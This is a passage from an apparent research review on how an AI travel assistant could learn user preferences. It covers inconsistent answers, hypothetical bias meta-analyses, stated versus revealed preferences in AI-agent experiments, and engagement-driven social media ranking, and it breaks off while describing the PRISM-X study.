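Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe asking people what they want as an intervention in how their preferences form. They review evidence that people tend to value something more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak. The GATE study found no sign that its questions had changed people's judgements, but its comparison group wrote about their preferences, which could have shaped those preferences too.

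An assistant can reduce the effect of inconsistent answers by relying on those that seem most robust. People's rankings were more stable than the prices they gave, so an assistant can be fairly confident about which of two equally expensive flights a traveller would prefer. It should be less confident about exactly how many dollars an hour is worth to the traveller, which is unfortunately the estimate it needs in the flight example.

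### Hard questions and repeated ones

Choosing questions by information gain favours easy ones while the hypotheses are far apart, but the questions get harder as the estimate improves. Once the assistant has narrowed *v* down to either $25 or $35, it has to ask about a price near $30 an hour, which is a hard choice for both kinds of traveller. If it offers to save three hours for $90, each will pick the flight that is better for them only 62% of the time. The answer yields 0.04 bits, compared with 0.69 for the first $150 question.

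The logistic model predicts more mistakes when the options are close in value, which fits the kidney results. But it also assumes that the traveller has an exact value to report. If they don't know what an hour is worth to within $10, further questions may only lead them to settle on a figure. An assistant that asks only when the answer could improve a booking has less reason to seek that much precision.

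Errors on close calls can also do more harm than errors on clear ones. Wu trained models to predict which AI replies people prefer, after reversing 30% of the answers in the training data. The models still learned most of what they otherwise would have when the reversed answers came from the clearest comparisons, but almost nothing when they came from the closest. This test is harsher than real life, because someone who can't decide would still get about half the close calls "right". Wu also found that the usual accuracy score can understate the damage. When a random 10% of the answers were wrong, the smaller model's score fell by less than one percentage point, but the model changed its preferred reply in 11% of test pairs.

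The assistant could measure a user's consistency by repeating questions, but this would take many repeats. If two answers to the same question disagree about 32% of the time, it takes about 84 repeats to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. At the pace of the kidney study, where 60 comparisons took about 22 minutes, those repeats would take about half an hour. It seems more practical to estimate typical consistency from many users, and to repeat a question to one user only when an important decision depends on the answer.

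### Remedies that researchers have tried

Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to remove preference reversals by giving 14 students careful instructions and letting them play the bets for real money. The students made every choice and set every price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their first two answers before the third. When they had chosen the safer bet, they still put a higher price on the riskier one 56% of the time, while the opposite reversal occurred 11% of the time. But the reminders covered only earlier answers to the same question, so nobody told the students when their choices and prices conflicted.

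According to Slovic, economists eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Earlier experiments that only offered larger payoffs had failed. A travel assistant can't penalize its users for inconsistent answers. Even consistent answers may be arbitrary. When Ariely and colleagues had people bid in groups for the chance to be paid to hear the noise, bids within each group converged, but groups that had started with a high number stayed far above those that had started with a low one.

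Another option is to discard unreliable answers. After the repeat test, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the comparisons in which people had called one reply much better. That is reasonable with noisy data, but the paper didn't test whether including the weaker preferences would have made its predictions worse. Discarding inconsistent people can change the result as well as reduce noise. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the less consistent half of participants gave ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. It is not known whether removing them produces better AI models.

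Keswani and colleagues also discuss giving recent answers more weight and using training methods that tolerate random errors, but they don't test either. The right method depends on why a person's answers change, so they suggest asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. A traveller who mentions a new baby or a terrible layover can help the assistant understand the change, but the choice blindness experiments show that people can also give convincing reasons for choices they never made.

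## Hypothetical answers compared with real choices

A traveller who consistently says "I'd pay $150 to save three hours" can still choose differently at the checkout, because the answer doesn't commit them to paying. Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the gap between what people say they would pay or choose and what they do when the choice is real. They have measured it since the 1970s, partly because governments want to value things that nobody sells, such as a protected forest, and companies want to price products that don't exist yet.

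### The same question, with and without money

The basic experiment offers people the same good in two conditions. In one they only state the most they would pay, and in the other they may actually have to pay it. Some researchers assign different people to each condition, and others ask the same people twice. They usually report a ratio:

ratio = average value when the question is hypothetical / average value when the money is real

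A ratio of 1 means that the two match, and 1.5 means that people overstate by 50%.

The second condition needs a rule that gives people no reason to bid more or less than the good is worth to them. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, describe the usual ones. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery, a person states the most they would pay, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the stated amount, the person must buy at the drawn price, and otherwise they can't buy.

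Suppose an airport lounge pass is worth $40 to the traveller. If they name $60, they may have to buy it for $50, and if they name $30, they may miss the chance to buy it for $35. Naming $40 avoids both risks. When people choose between products instead of naming prices, the experimenter can announce that one of their choices, picked at random, will be binding.

Studies differ widely on how closely hypothetical answers match real choices. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues, 2019) cites a study about protecting rainforest in which men said they would give $72.22 on average but gave $6.14, and women said $27.97 but gave $3.23. By contrast, a 1987 study found that people bought strawberries much as they had said they would, although a later reanalysis concluded that they had overstated by 58% on average.

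### What the meta-analyses found

Several meta-analyses have combined these experiments. List and Gallet's 2001 analysis covered 29 studies and concluded that people overstate by a factor of about three. Murphy, Allen and colleagues rechecked it in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005) and found that some of its conclusions depended on very few observations. For example, List and Gallet had reported more bias when people said what they would accept to give something up than when they said what they would pay to get it. That difference came from two extreme results in a single study, which had also used different types of question in the hypothetical and real conditions.

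Murphy and colleagues therefore kept only studies that asked how much money people would pay and used the same type of question both times. The average ratio was still 2.60, but the median was only 1.35, and half of the ratios were between 0.85 and 1.50.

*Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) expanded the evidence to 131 studies and focused on what makes the bias larger or smaller. Kanya and colleagues added more studies of health products, such as treated mosquito nets. In studies that counted how many people agreed to pay a given price, they found that the odds of agreeing were 2.37 times as high when the question was hypothetical. At that rate, if 30% of people would really buy something, about half would say they would.

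*Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2019) compiles 462 comparisons. Schmidt and Bijmolt looked only at private goods, meaning things people buy for themselves, with 24,347 hypothetical observations and 20,656 real ones. They estimated an overstatement of 21%, by far the lowest figure.

| Meta-analysis | Goods | Studies | Comparisons | Average ratio | Median ratio |
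|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | Private and public | 29 | 58 | about 3 | – |
| Murphy and colleagues | Private and public | 28 | 83 | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Kanya and colleagues, simple average | Private and public | 50 papers in all | 84 | 3.2 | – |
| Kanya and colleagues, weighted average | Private and public | 50 papers in all | 54 | 1.79 | – |
| Atozou and colleagues | Private and public | 87 | 462 | 2.11 | 1.41 |
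| Schmidt and Bijmolt | Private only | 77 | 115 | 1.21 | – |

### Why the averages differ

A few extreme results account for much of the difference. In Murphy and colleagues' data, the ten largest ratios of hypothetical to real value averaged 10.3 and the other 73 averaged 1.54. The researchers found nothing the ten had in common, and they warn against dismissing those results as flukes. Schmidt and Bijmolt left out two results in which people overstated what they would pay by factors of about eight and nine.

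The method of averaging also affects the result. If one study finds a ratio of 10 and another finds 1, their ordinary average is 5.5, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 3.2. Schmidt and Bijmolt averaged the logarithms. Kanya and colleagues did too for their weighted average, which also gave more weight to precise studies and left out those that didn't report enough detail.

Some studies measured more than hypothetical bias because they also changed the type of question between the hypothetical and real conditions. Kanya and colleagues found this in about a quarter of their comparisons, including 90% of the health comparisons. In 12 comparisons, people answered an open question in the hypothetical condition and took part in an auction in the real one, so part of the gap between the conditions may come from the auction.

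What people bid with real money can also vary with how a study is run. Schmidt and Bijmolt estimate that people overstate what they would pay by 9% when asked directly about an everyday product, but by 33% in studies where they practise with mock auctions before bidding real money. Practice may have taught people to bid less, but only 12 of the 115 comparisons included it, and those may have differed in other ways.

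The meta-analyses also differ on what affects the bias. Murphy and colleagues found more of it among students, while Schmidt and Bijmolt found less. Murphy and colleagues point out that all the student studies they included took place in laboratories, so they couldn't tell whether the students or the setting caused the larger bias.

### When answers match choices

The rainforest and strawberry studies suggest that people predict their own behaviour better for private goods than for public goods, which benefit everybody whether or not they pay. That seems plausible, since someone can support a good cause in a survey without paying anything. Kanya and colleagues' simple averages fit this pattern, with a ratio of 4.92 for purely public goods and 2.49 for purely private ones.

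However, Atozou and colleagues found almost identical medians, 1.39 for public goods and 1.41 for private ones. Among the earlier meta-analyses they list, three found less bias for private goods, one found more and one found no significant difference. Researchers tend to use auctions for private goods and referendum-style votes for public ones, so it is hard to separate the effect of the type of good from the effect of how the question is asked.

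Familiarity probably reduces hypothetical bias, though the evidence is uneven. *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012) reports that models of the bias improved substantially when they included how familiar the task was and what cues its setting gave. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that people asked directly overstated what they would pay by 9% for convenience goods and 28% for specialty goods, which take a lot of effort to search for and compare. But Schmidt and Bijmolt found no extra bias for innovative products and no significant benefit from letting people try a product first, although both effects would be expected if unfamiliarity were the main cause.

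Murphy and colleagues conclude that the bias grows with the amount people state. Their simplest model predicts a ratio of stated to real value of 1.84 when people say $7 and 2.59 when they say $27. Part of this pattern may be automatic, because a study that happens to collect inflated answers will have both a high stated amount and a high ratio. Schmidt and Bijmolt avoided this problem by using the real value instead of the stated amount. In their data, a good worth $100 more had a ratio only about 2% higher, a difference that wasn't clearly distinguishable from chance.

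#### Direct and indirect questions

Researchers can ask people directly what they would pay for a product, or whether they would pay a particular price. With an indirect method, such as conjoint analysis, they have people choose among products at different prices, and use those choices to estimate the highest price at which someone would still rather buy a product than buy nothing.

Marketing researchers have commonly assumed that indirect methods are more accurate, because choosing among products resembles shopping and doesn't draw so much attention to the price. Schmidt and Bijmolt quote a pricing textbook that calls the results of direct questioning "at best useless". They tested this assumption and found the reverse:

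| Type of good | Overstatement with direct questions | Overstatement with indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience goods | 9% | 19% |
| Specialty goods | 28% | 40% |

Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest two reasons. People may make their first choice fairly arbitrarily and keep the rest consistent with it, as Ariely and colleagues' participants did with prices. They may also compare prices with each other and focus less on how high they all are. The difference remained in several versions of the analysis, but only 30 of the 115 comparisons used indirect questions.

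Murphy and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they found less bias when people chose than when they named a price. But they counted a yes-or-no question about a single price as a choice, while Schmidt and Bijmolt counted it as direct. This difference in classification can't explain the whole disagreement, because Penn and Hu found less bias in choice experiments specifically. Penn and Hu included public goods, for which naming a price may be especially hard.

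The flight assistant uses an indirect method when it estimates *v* from choices between itineraries. Schmidt and Bijmolt's results give no reason to assume that this estimate is more accurate than a direct answer.

### Remedies

Researchers have tried many ways of reducing the bias. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, list more than a dozen, some applied before people answer and some afterwards. Four kinds are most relevant here:

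- Warn people. A "cheap talk" script explains that people tend to overstate what they would pay, and asks them to answer as if the money were real.
- Discount unsure answers. The researcher asks how certain people are, and may count an uncertain yes as a no.
- Make the answer count. The researcher makes some choices binding, or tells people that their answers may influence a real decision.
- Combine stated choices with observed ones, and use the observed choices to correct the estimate.

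Murphy and colleagues had nine studies that reported results both with and without such a correction, and in all nine the average ratio was lower with it. Across the nine, the average fell from 5.42 to 1.59 and the median from 2.66 to 1.18. Much of the improvement probably reflects how large the bias was to begin with, so a similar reduction is unlikely where people overstate by only a third. In Atozou and colleagues' larger sample, the difference was smaller, with a median of 1.58 without correction and 1.08 with it, though these comparisons came partly from different studies.

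Those figures combine several remedies. Penn and Hu examined warnings, certainty questions and consequences separately and found each associated with significantly less bias. Using an auction instead of a conventional method such as a referendum vote made little difference, though many researchers had expected it to help.

#### Warnings and unsure answers

An assistant could easily give a warning or ask how sure the traveller is, but deciding how to use an unsure answer is harder. Lowering β isn't enough to correct a bias in one direction. If people tend to overstate, an unsure yes is more likely to be wrong than an unsure no, so the assistant should discount the yes more heavily.

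Corrections can also go too far. In Atozou and colleagues' data, half of the corrected comparisons had a ratio of 1.08 or less, and some of those people may have understated what they would pay. A market researcher surveying a thousand people may accept such errors because some cancel out, but a travel assistant has only one user. If it counts every hesitant yes as a no, it could rule out a flight that a cautious person would have been glad to take.

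#### Real consequences

*Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis* (Schramm, 2025) combined 134 results from 34 articles, with 12,980 participants. Giving people's choices a chance of becoming real raised the hit rate, the share of choices the resulting model predicted correctly, by 12%. The improvement was larger when that chance was higher, and larger for services and durable goods than for things people use up quickly. A summary from Schramm's university, OVGU's *A new meta-analysis published in Marketing Letters*, adds that the improvement was also larger with adaptive conjoint analysis, in which earlier answers determine later questions.

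Most of these experiments did not follow people beyond the laboratory or survey, but Wlömert and Eggers did in *Predicting New Service Adoption with Conjoint Analysis* (2016). They surveyed 2,679 music consumers about a new service and, five months after its launch, checked which of them had adopted it. Predictions were more accurate when the survey choices had real consequences.

An assistant booking a flight can ask about a real choice without having to supply the money at stake. If it asks "Shall I book the faster flight for $150 more?", a yes costs the traveller $150. An almost identical question in a setup interview has no such consequence, so the assistant should record which kind of question each answer came from.

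#### Combining the two kinds of answer

If an assistant has both kinds of answer, it can fit one user model to all of them. The hypothetical answers cover options that the traveller has never bought, and the real bookings correct the general level. Haghani and colleagues point out that the two kinds of data usually contain different amounts of error, so the response model has to treat them differently. One simple version gives hypothetical answers their own rationality parameter, β*ₕ*, and a multiplier, *m*. For an offer to save three hours for $150, this gives

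P(says yes | *v*) = σ(β*ₕ* × [*m* × 3*v* − 150])

Suppose *m* is 2, so the traveller answers as though time were worth twice what they would really pay for it, and β*ₕ* is still 1/30. Starting from equal priors, a yes raises the average of *v* to $63 for the corrected assistant and $82 for the uncorrected one. If a faster flight costs $200 more and saves three hours, the corrected assistant values those hours at $190 and books the cheaper flight, while the uncorrected one values them at $247 and books the faster flight.

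Choosing *m* from the meta-analyses is difficult because ratios vary so much between goods, and for travel time even the direction is doubtful. Haghani and colleagues quote a 2019 paper by Krčál and colleagues, which says most studies find that people value saving travel time substantially *less* in surveys than their real choices imply. If that also applies to layovers, *m* should be below 1, and halving the traveller's stated value would make the estimate worse. It seems safer to start with a wide range of possible values for *m* and narrow it as the traveller makes real bookings.

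### Getting amounts right and getting rankings right

An assistant that only ranks options may not need accurate amounts. If two flights have the same fare, an inflated value of time doesn't change which one ranks higher, and overstating every value by the same percentage doesn't change any ranking.

Once the fares differ, the size of the overstatement matters again. Suppose a traveller who would really pay $30 to save an hour overstates this by 35%, the median in Murphy and colleagues, and so seems willing to pay $40.50. If one flight saves three hours but costs $100 more, the time saved seems to be worth $121.50 when it is really worth $90. The assistant would rank that flight first when it should come second, because the overstatement raises the apparent value of the time but not the difference in fare.

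The order can also change if people overstate some things more than others. If a convenience product is worth $22 to someone and a specialty product is worth $20, Schmidt and Bijmolt's figures for direct questions imply that the person would say about $24 and $26. Such reversals happen only when the real values are close, so the person loses little from a mistake.

*Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) shows why checking average amounts isn't enough to rule this out. Several recent experiments found no significant difference between average answers under real and hypothetical stakes, and some researchers took this as a reason to stop paying participants. Fitzgerald objects that experiments usually aim to measure a difference, such as how much more people will pay for food with a sustainability label.

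Suppose people would actually pay $4 for a food with or without a certain label, but in a survey they say they would pay $4 without it and $6 with it. A test using only the unlabelled food would find no hypothetical bias, even though the survey overstates the value of the label by $2. Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that had varied both whether the stakes were real and another factor. The bias in the average answer often predicted the bias in the effect of that factor poorly, and the two biases sometimes had opposite signs.

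A ranking depends on differences of this kind, so it can be wrong even when the average amounts are accurate, and right even when they are inflated. Schramm's result suggests that hypothetical stakes make predictions of which option people will choose somewhat less accurate, since those predictions improved when the choices had real consequences.

Predicting whether people will choose anything at all appears to be harder. *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) combined six studies that compared predictions from surveys with what the same people did about real health services or products. The predictions were right for 88% of people who took up what was on offer, but for only 34% of those who declined. If half of a population actually accepted a service, predictions with those error rates would put the figure at 77%.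 A later review, *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues), found that accuracy depended on the type of treatment or service, the setting and the method of analysis.

The traveller's assistant faces both kinds of decision. Hypothetical answers may be enough to show that the traveller prefers a morning departure to an evening one at the same fare. But the assistant should ask again whether they will pay $150 for it, or take the trip at all, when the fares are real and a yes leads to a booking.

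## What people tell AI systems and what they then choose

An AI assistant often has two records of what its user wants. One is what the user has told it, in instructions or on a settings page, and the other is what the user has chosen before. Researchers have recently begun to compare how well each predicts what people choose next.

### A written prompt or thirteen choices

Ellis and Huang ran the comparison with 267 adults in the United States. Each person made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. They next wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them, and could look back at their 13 choices while writing it. They then made 13 new choices between similar lotteries. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 got the first 13 choices, another got the prompt, and both predicted the new choices. The agents' decisions could determine a person's bonus, so people had a reason to write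 a good prompt.

| What the AI agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between 74% and 71% is small but statistically significant. An agent that knew nothing about the person already got 65% right, so the prompts added about 6 percentage points and the choices about 9. As few as two choices did as well as the prompt, provided they weren't easy ones. When one lottery is clearly better, nearly everybody picks it, so the choice reveals little about the person.

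Ellis and Huang conclude that people had trouble putting their preferences into words. Claude's prompts show that words can carry about as much information as the choices. Claude's prompts were also more than six times as long as people's, and contained the words "expected" and "value" about seven times as often.

But this doesn't explain why people's own prompts were worse. People may not have known what pattern their choices followed, may have known it but described it badly, or may not have wanted to write much. The choices had a smaller advantage over the prompts among people who were more patient or more comfortable with AI, which fits the last two explanations better than the first.

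The results also differed greatly from person to person. The choices predicted better than the prompt for 46% of people, the prompt predicted better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Each person had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Among people for whom the pick made a difference, 56% picked the better agent, which is not significantly better than guessing.

Lotteries differ only in their prizes and probabilities, which were all on the screen, so nobody could forget to mention something like a layover. That should have helped the prompts. But the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, which helps a system that works from past choices. An instruction like "never risk money I need for rent" could apply to decisions unlike any the person has made before, and this experiment didn't test that. People don't always make the same choice twice, so even a perfect description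 of their preferences would score below 100%.

### When everyone has the same goal

The people writing prompts about lotteries had to work out what they wanted as well as describe it. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra removed the first task by giving everyone the same goal. People wrote instructions for AI agents that would negotiate the price of a used Toyota Camry with other people's agents, and they earned larger bonuses when their agents did better. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so both gained from any price in between. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked.

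The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated with each other directly. The text of the instructions accounted for about 63% of the variation. The writers' characteristics accounted for about 17%, although the agents had no information about them. A better model made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an AI agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency" and suggest it could become a new source of inequality.

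However, these instructions had to contain bargaining tactics as well as a goal, so a person could convey what they wanted and still do badly by choosing poor tactics. A travel assistant needs to learn the goal from its user, but it should be able to search for flights without being told how.

### General priorities and specific requests

Settings pages usually ask about preferences in broad terms, such as whether answers should be accurate, concise or creative. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested how well such priorities match the answers people score highly. They used scored AI replies from the PRISM dataset. Before their conversations with the models, 1,396 people had rated how important seven qualities were to them, including factuality, creativity and safety. In each conversation, up to four models answered the person's opening message, and the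 person scored every answer. This produced 29,347 scored responses from 21 models.

To compare priorities with scores, Chen and colleagues had to measure how much of each quality a response had, and the result depended on the method. Their simplest measures came from the text. For factuality, a program counted numbers and capitalised words such as names. By these measures, people who gave a quality higher priority did not, on average, reward it more.

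They also measured each model's reputation, meaning how factual, creative or safe other participants had found its responses. People who said they cared more about a quality did give relatively higher scores to models with a reputation for it. This effect disappeared when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the reputation for a different quality, so it wasn't just that good models scored well. But raising both the priority and the reputation by one standard deviation added less than one point out of 100 to the score.

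Response length mattered much more, and the survey had never asked about it. A response one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings also raised scores, and refusals lowered them. (The models dated from late 2023 and had a cap on length, so people may feel differently about today's longer answers.)

Some people brought up length unprompted in written comments after a conversation, and those comments predicted their behaviour. People who had asked for shorter answers gave less credit for length in later conversations, and people who had asked for longer answers gave more. Their relative priorities among the seven qualities didn't predict this. The program that searched the comments probably missed about four in five such requests and mislabelled some others, so the real connection could be stronger or weaker than the estimate.

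#### Why priorities and scores didn't match

People may not know what drives their judgements. If so, better questions won't help much, and a system should learn from behaviour instead. But poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the same priorities did match people's scores when the comparison used reputations.

The text measures may be a bigger problem. Counting numbers and names doesn't capture what people mean by "factual", and the counts had almost no relation to how factual people found a response. People did tend to find longer responses more factual, so someone who says they want facts and then rewards length may be acting consistently with their own understanding of the word. This explanation has the most support, although reputations also have a statistical advantage because each one averages many people's opinions and so contains less random error than a count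 from a single response.

What people reward also depends on what they asked for. They rewarded length more when the opening message was long or the topic was controversial. A user who asks for short answers may want them only for quick factual questions, which a single length setting can't represent.

#### How much personal information helped

Chen and colleagues then tried to predict which of two responses a person would score higher. A model trained on everyone's scores, with no personal information, was right for 65.8% of pairs. Adding people's stated priorities did not detectably improve accuracy. The most useful personal information was the requests people made in written comments, which added 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct pair in every 770. Improving the general model added 1.11 points. PRISM-X, a follow-up with some of the same people, also found only marginal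 gains from personal data.

People did differ in how much they rewarded length, and the differences persisted across conversations. But half of them had six conversations or fewer, which is too few to estimate one person's taste. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's taste separately from two halves of that person's conversations, the correlation between the two estimates averaged only 0.02 across all the features.

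### Readers' tastes

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) collected many more choices from each person. Sixty readers answered a survey about their reading habits, favourite genres and the qualities they valued in a text. They then chose one extract from each of 100 pairs. The extracts were about 150 words long and came from novels, poems, online stories and AI-written fiction. Readers agreed only slightly about which extracts were better, so there was plenty of individual taste to predict.

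| Information about the reader | Held-out choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Survey answers and demographic details, given to a language model | 61.4% |
| Profile that a language model wrote from 90 choices | 61.4% |
| Both of these together | 61.3% |
| 90 choices, used to train a separate model for each reader | 75.8% |

Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences were of limited use. The 75.8% is somewhat too high because they kept the version of each trained model that did best on the test choices. Even so, a trained model reached about 70% with only 15 choices.

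However, the survey did as well as a written profile based on 90 choices, so the advantage of choices depended on how the system used them. A written description preserved nearly all the useful information in choices about lotteries but lost much of it in choices about fiction. Literary taste may be harder to put into words than attitudes to risk, even for a language model, but the reading study also used older and smaller models to write and apply the profiles.

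### What people think influences them

People can also be wrong about which information they rely on. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people imagine buying four Amazon products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. After reading a product's description, people saw an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order. They rated the product at each stage, so the researchers could measure how far each source moved their ratings. They also ranked the sources by helpfulness.

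People ranked the AI summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but the summary affected their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. The source they ranked higher was the more influential one about two-thirds of the time. When it wasn't, they had usually underrated the summary.

Wang and colleagues describe this as unrecognised reliance. However, the analysis was exploratory, and information can be helpful without influencing a rating. AI summaries moved ratings much more when people saw them first, and the reviews they read afterwards could have helped by confirming the summary. The study is better evidence that people overlook the effect of a first impression than that they misjudge what is useful to them.

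### When behaviour is the worse guide

The lottery and reading studies treat people's choices as the correct measure of what they want. But people sometimes make choices they later regret, and a system that learns from those choices will encourage more of them.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied this on Twitter, now X. Twitter ranked posts by how likely a user was to engage with them, for example by replying, reposting or lingering. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten posts this ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Each user answered questions about both sets of posts, shown in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

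The posts ranked by Twitter's algorithm expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and they left users feeling worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking selected, although earlier experiments at Twitter had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. Milli and colleagues also built a timeline from the posts each user said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that users already agreed with.

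Only political posts showed this mismatch, and the answers cost people nothing. Some may have said they wanted less outrage because it sounded better.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how even a well-meaning platform could make this mistake. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad might have been right.

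In their mathematical model, every user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. When a post appeals to the impulsive side, the user moves on to the next post without deciding to. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay. If a post has probability *p* of appealing to the impulsive side, a user who has already had enough will look at this many more posts on average:

extra posts = *p* / (1 − *p*)

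Suppose each post the user values is worth 2 units to them, extra posts are worth nothing, and looking at any post takes time worth 1 unit.

| Valued posts | *p* | Extra posts | Session length | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 80% | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 8 | 50% | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | 90% | 9 | 14 | −4 |

A session of nine posts may be worth 1 unit to the user or 7, and a platform that measures only session length can't tell which. It could keep making posts more tempting and see sessions grow from 6 posts to 9 while the user benefits less and less. At 90%, a visit would do the user more harm than good. The user would then abruptly stop visiting, because the user's reflective side decides whether to open the site.

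### Which source should win

When a user's words and actions conflict, a system has to follow one or find some compromise. Ellis and Huang judge their AI agents by people's later choices, as economists often do, because choices have consequences. They acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear if the person is short-sighted or says what sounds respectable. Kleinberg and colleagues favor what people want on reflection, but they assume, without trying to prove it, that these are people's real preferences. Milli and colleagues want ranking systems to balance engagement with what users say they value.

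Ellis and Huang gave language models both a person's prompt and their choices. When the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. The difference may come from how the companies train their models, but the experiment didn't test that. Letting users decide which source to trust isn't a reliable solution, because in the lottery experiment they were hardly better than chance at picking the one that worked for them.

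A system could instead aim for the user's informed preference, which behaviour sometimes shows better than words do. A traveller who has forgotten how unpleasant their last layover was may say that layovers don't bother them, while their habit of paying for direct flights reflects years of experience. Behaviour can also mislead, as when a traveller books expensive flights only because they always book in a hurry. Even the Twitter survey didn't measure informed preferences, because it gave users time to consider each post but no new facts about how the posts affected them.

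An assistant can get closer to an informed preference by showing the user the conflict. It could point out that the traveller said layovers didn't matter but has paid at least $100 to avoid one on four of their last five trips, and ask which it should go by. The answer would still be a stated preference, but the traveller would give it knowing how they had booked before. The assistant should show the actual bookings as well as its own summary, because in the choice blindness experiments, people often accepted a false account of what they had chosen. Asking takes the user's time, so it makes sense only when the answer could change a booking.

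### When stated wants predicted choices

What users said they wanted was most useful when it concerned something specific that the system could measure directly, such as the length of an answer. Their reasons for individual choices were less useful. In the PRISM data, the reasons people gave matched how they perceived a response fairly closely, but had little connection with the measured features of its text. A user may be right that they chose an answer because it was helpful, but the system can't learn from that what to write next time.

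To help predict choices, a stated want also has to distinguish one person from another. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung and colleagues grouped readers by the extracts they chose. All nine members of one group had said they liked crime, mystery or thrillers, and the group tended to choose suspenseful extracts. But most members of several groups with different tastes had said they read to expand their view of the world, so that answer was little help in predicting their choices.

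Prompts worked about as well as choices for people whose preferences followed a simple rule. Some of the lotteries tested for a well-known inconsistency, in which a person prefers a smaller prize for certain to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefers a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. Someone who gave each prize a fixed utility would not switch, because the second pair of chances is the first pair divided by four. Ellis and Huang counted up to four such effects per person. Among the quarter of people who showed none, choices had no significant advantage over prompts. With each additional effect, the accuracy of prompts fell by 4.1 percentage points and that of choices by 2.6. These people's preferences may have been harder to describe, or they may have been making mistakes they would not have described in a prompt.

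This suggests that a travel assistant should ask about limits it can check against a list of flights, such as the longest layover the traveller will accept or whether they would ever spend a night in an airport. If the traveller says only that comfort matters more to them than price, the assistant still can't work out how much they would pay to avoid an hour of waiting, and would probably learn more by asking them to choose between a few real flights.

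## How complete systems perform with real people

Suppose a travel assistant asks a user ten questions and then correctly predicts 70% of the flights they choose. To judge that result, we need to know how often the assistant would have been right without asking, and the highest accuracy it could have reached given that the user sometimes contradicts themselves.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test of the whole loop, from the first question to the final decision, has four parts:

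- Real people answer the questions, with their usual impatience, vagueness and mistakes.
- The researchers score the system on held-out choices, and people judge the results without knowing which system produced them.
- Another version of the system asks nothing and treats everyone as average. This matters because averages can do well. In the CAPE experiments, the average profile of earlier users scored 72–82% before the first question.
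- The researchers measure how consistent people are, which limits how well any system could do.

Suppose the assistant would have been right 65% of the time without asking, and the traveller departs from their usual answer 20% of the time. Even a system that knew all their usual answers would then be right only 80% of the time, so the ten questions achieved a third of what was possible:

share of possible gain = (70 − 65) / (80 − 65) = 1/3

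This traveller would give the same answer twice only 68% of the time, so a researcher who used that repeat rate as the limit would wrongly conclude that the assistant had already passed it.

Few studies have all four parts. The GATE and OPEN experiments tested predictions of real people's held-out judgements, but in a single short session. Anthropic's data on Claude Code come from real work but include no comparison with an agent that never asks.

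### Four models and the people who had trained them

The largest test with real people is by Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. In 2025, 530 people from 52 countries who had scored AI replies for the PRISM dataset about two years earlier came back to compare four models:

- a generic model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1
- a pooled model, which Kirk and colleagues made by training the generic one further on everybody's PRISM choices together
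- an individual model, trained on the same choices but with a short numerical code for each person, which it reads before that person's message
- a prompted model, a generic Llama model that gets a written description of the person, covering either demographic details alone or also a profile based on their past statements and choices

Each person had four rounds of conversation. One could be about anything, and the others were about their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they wrote an opening message, saw replies from the four models and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and stated the most they would pay for each per week. They didn't know which model was which.

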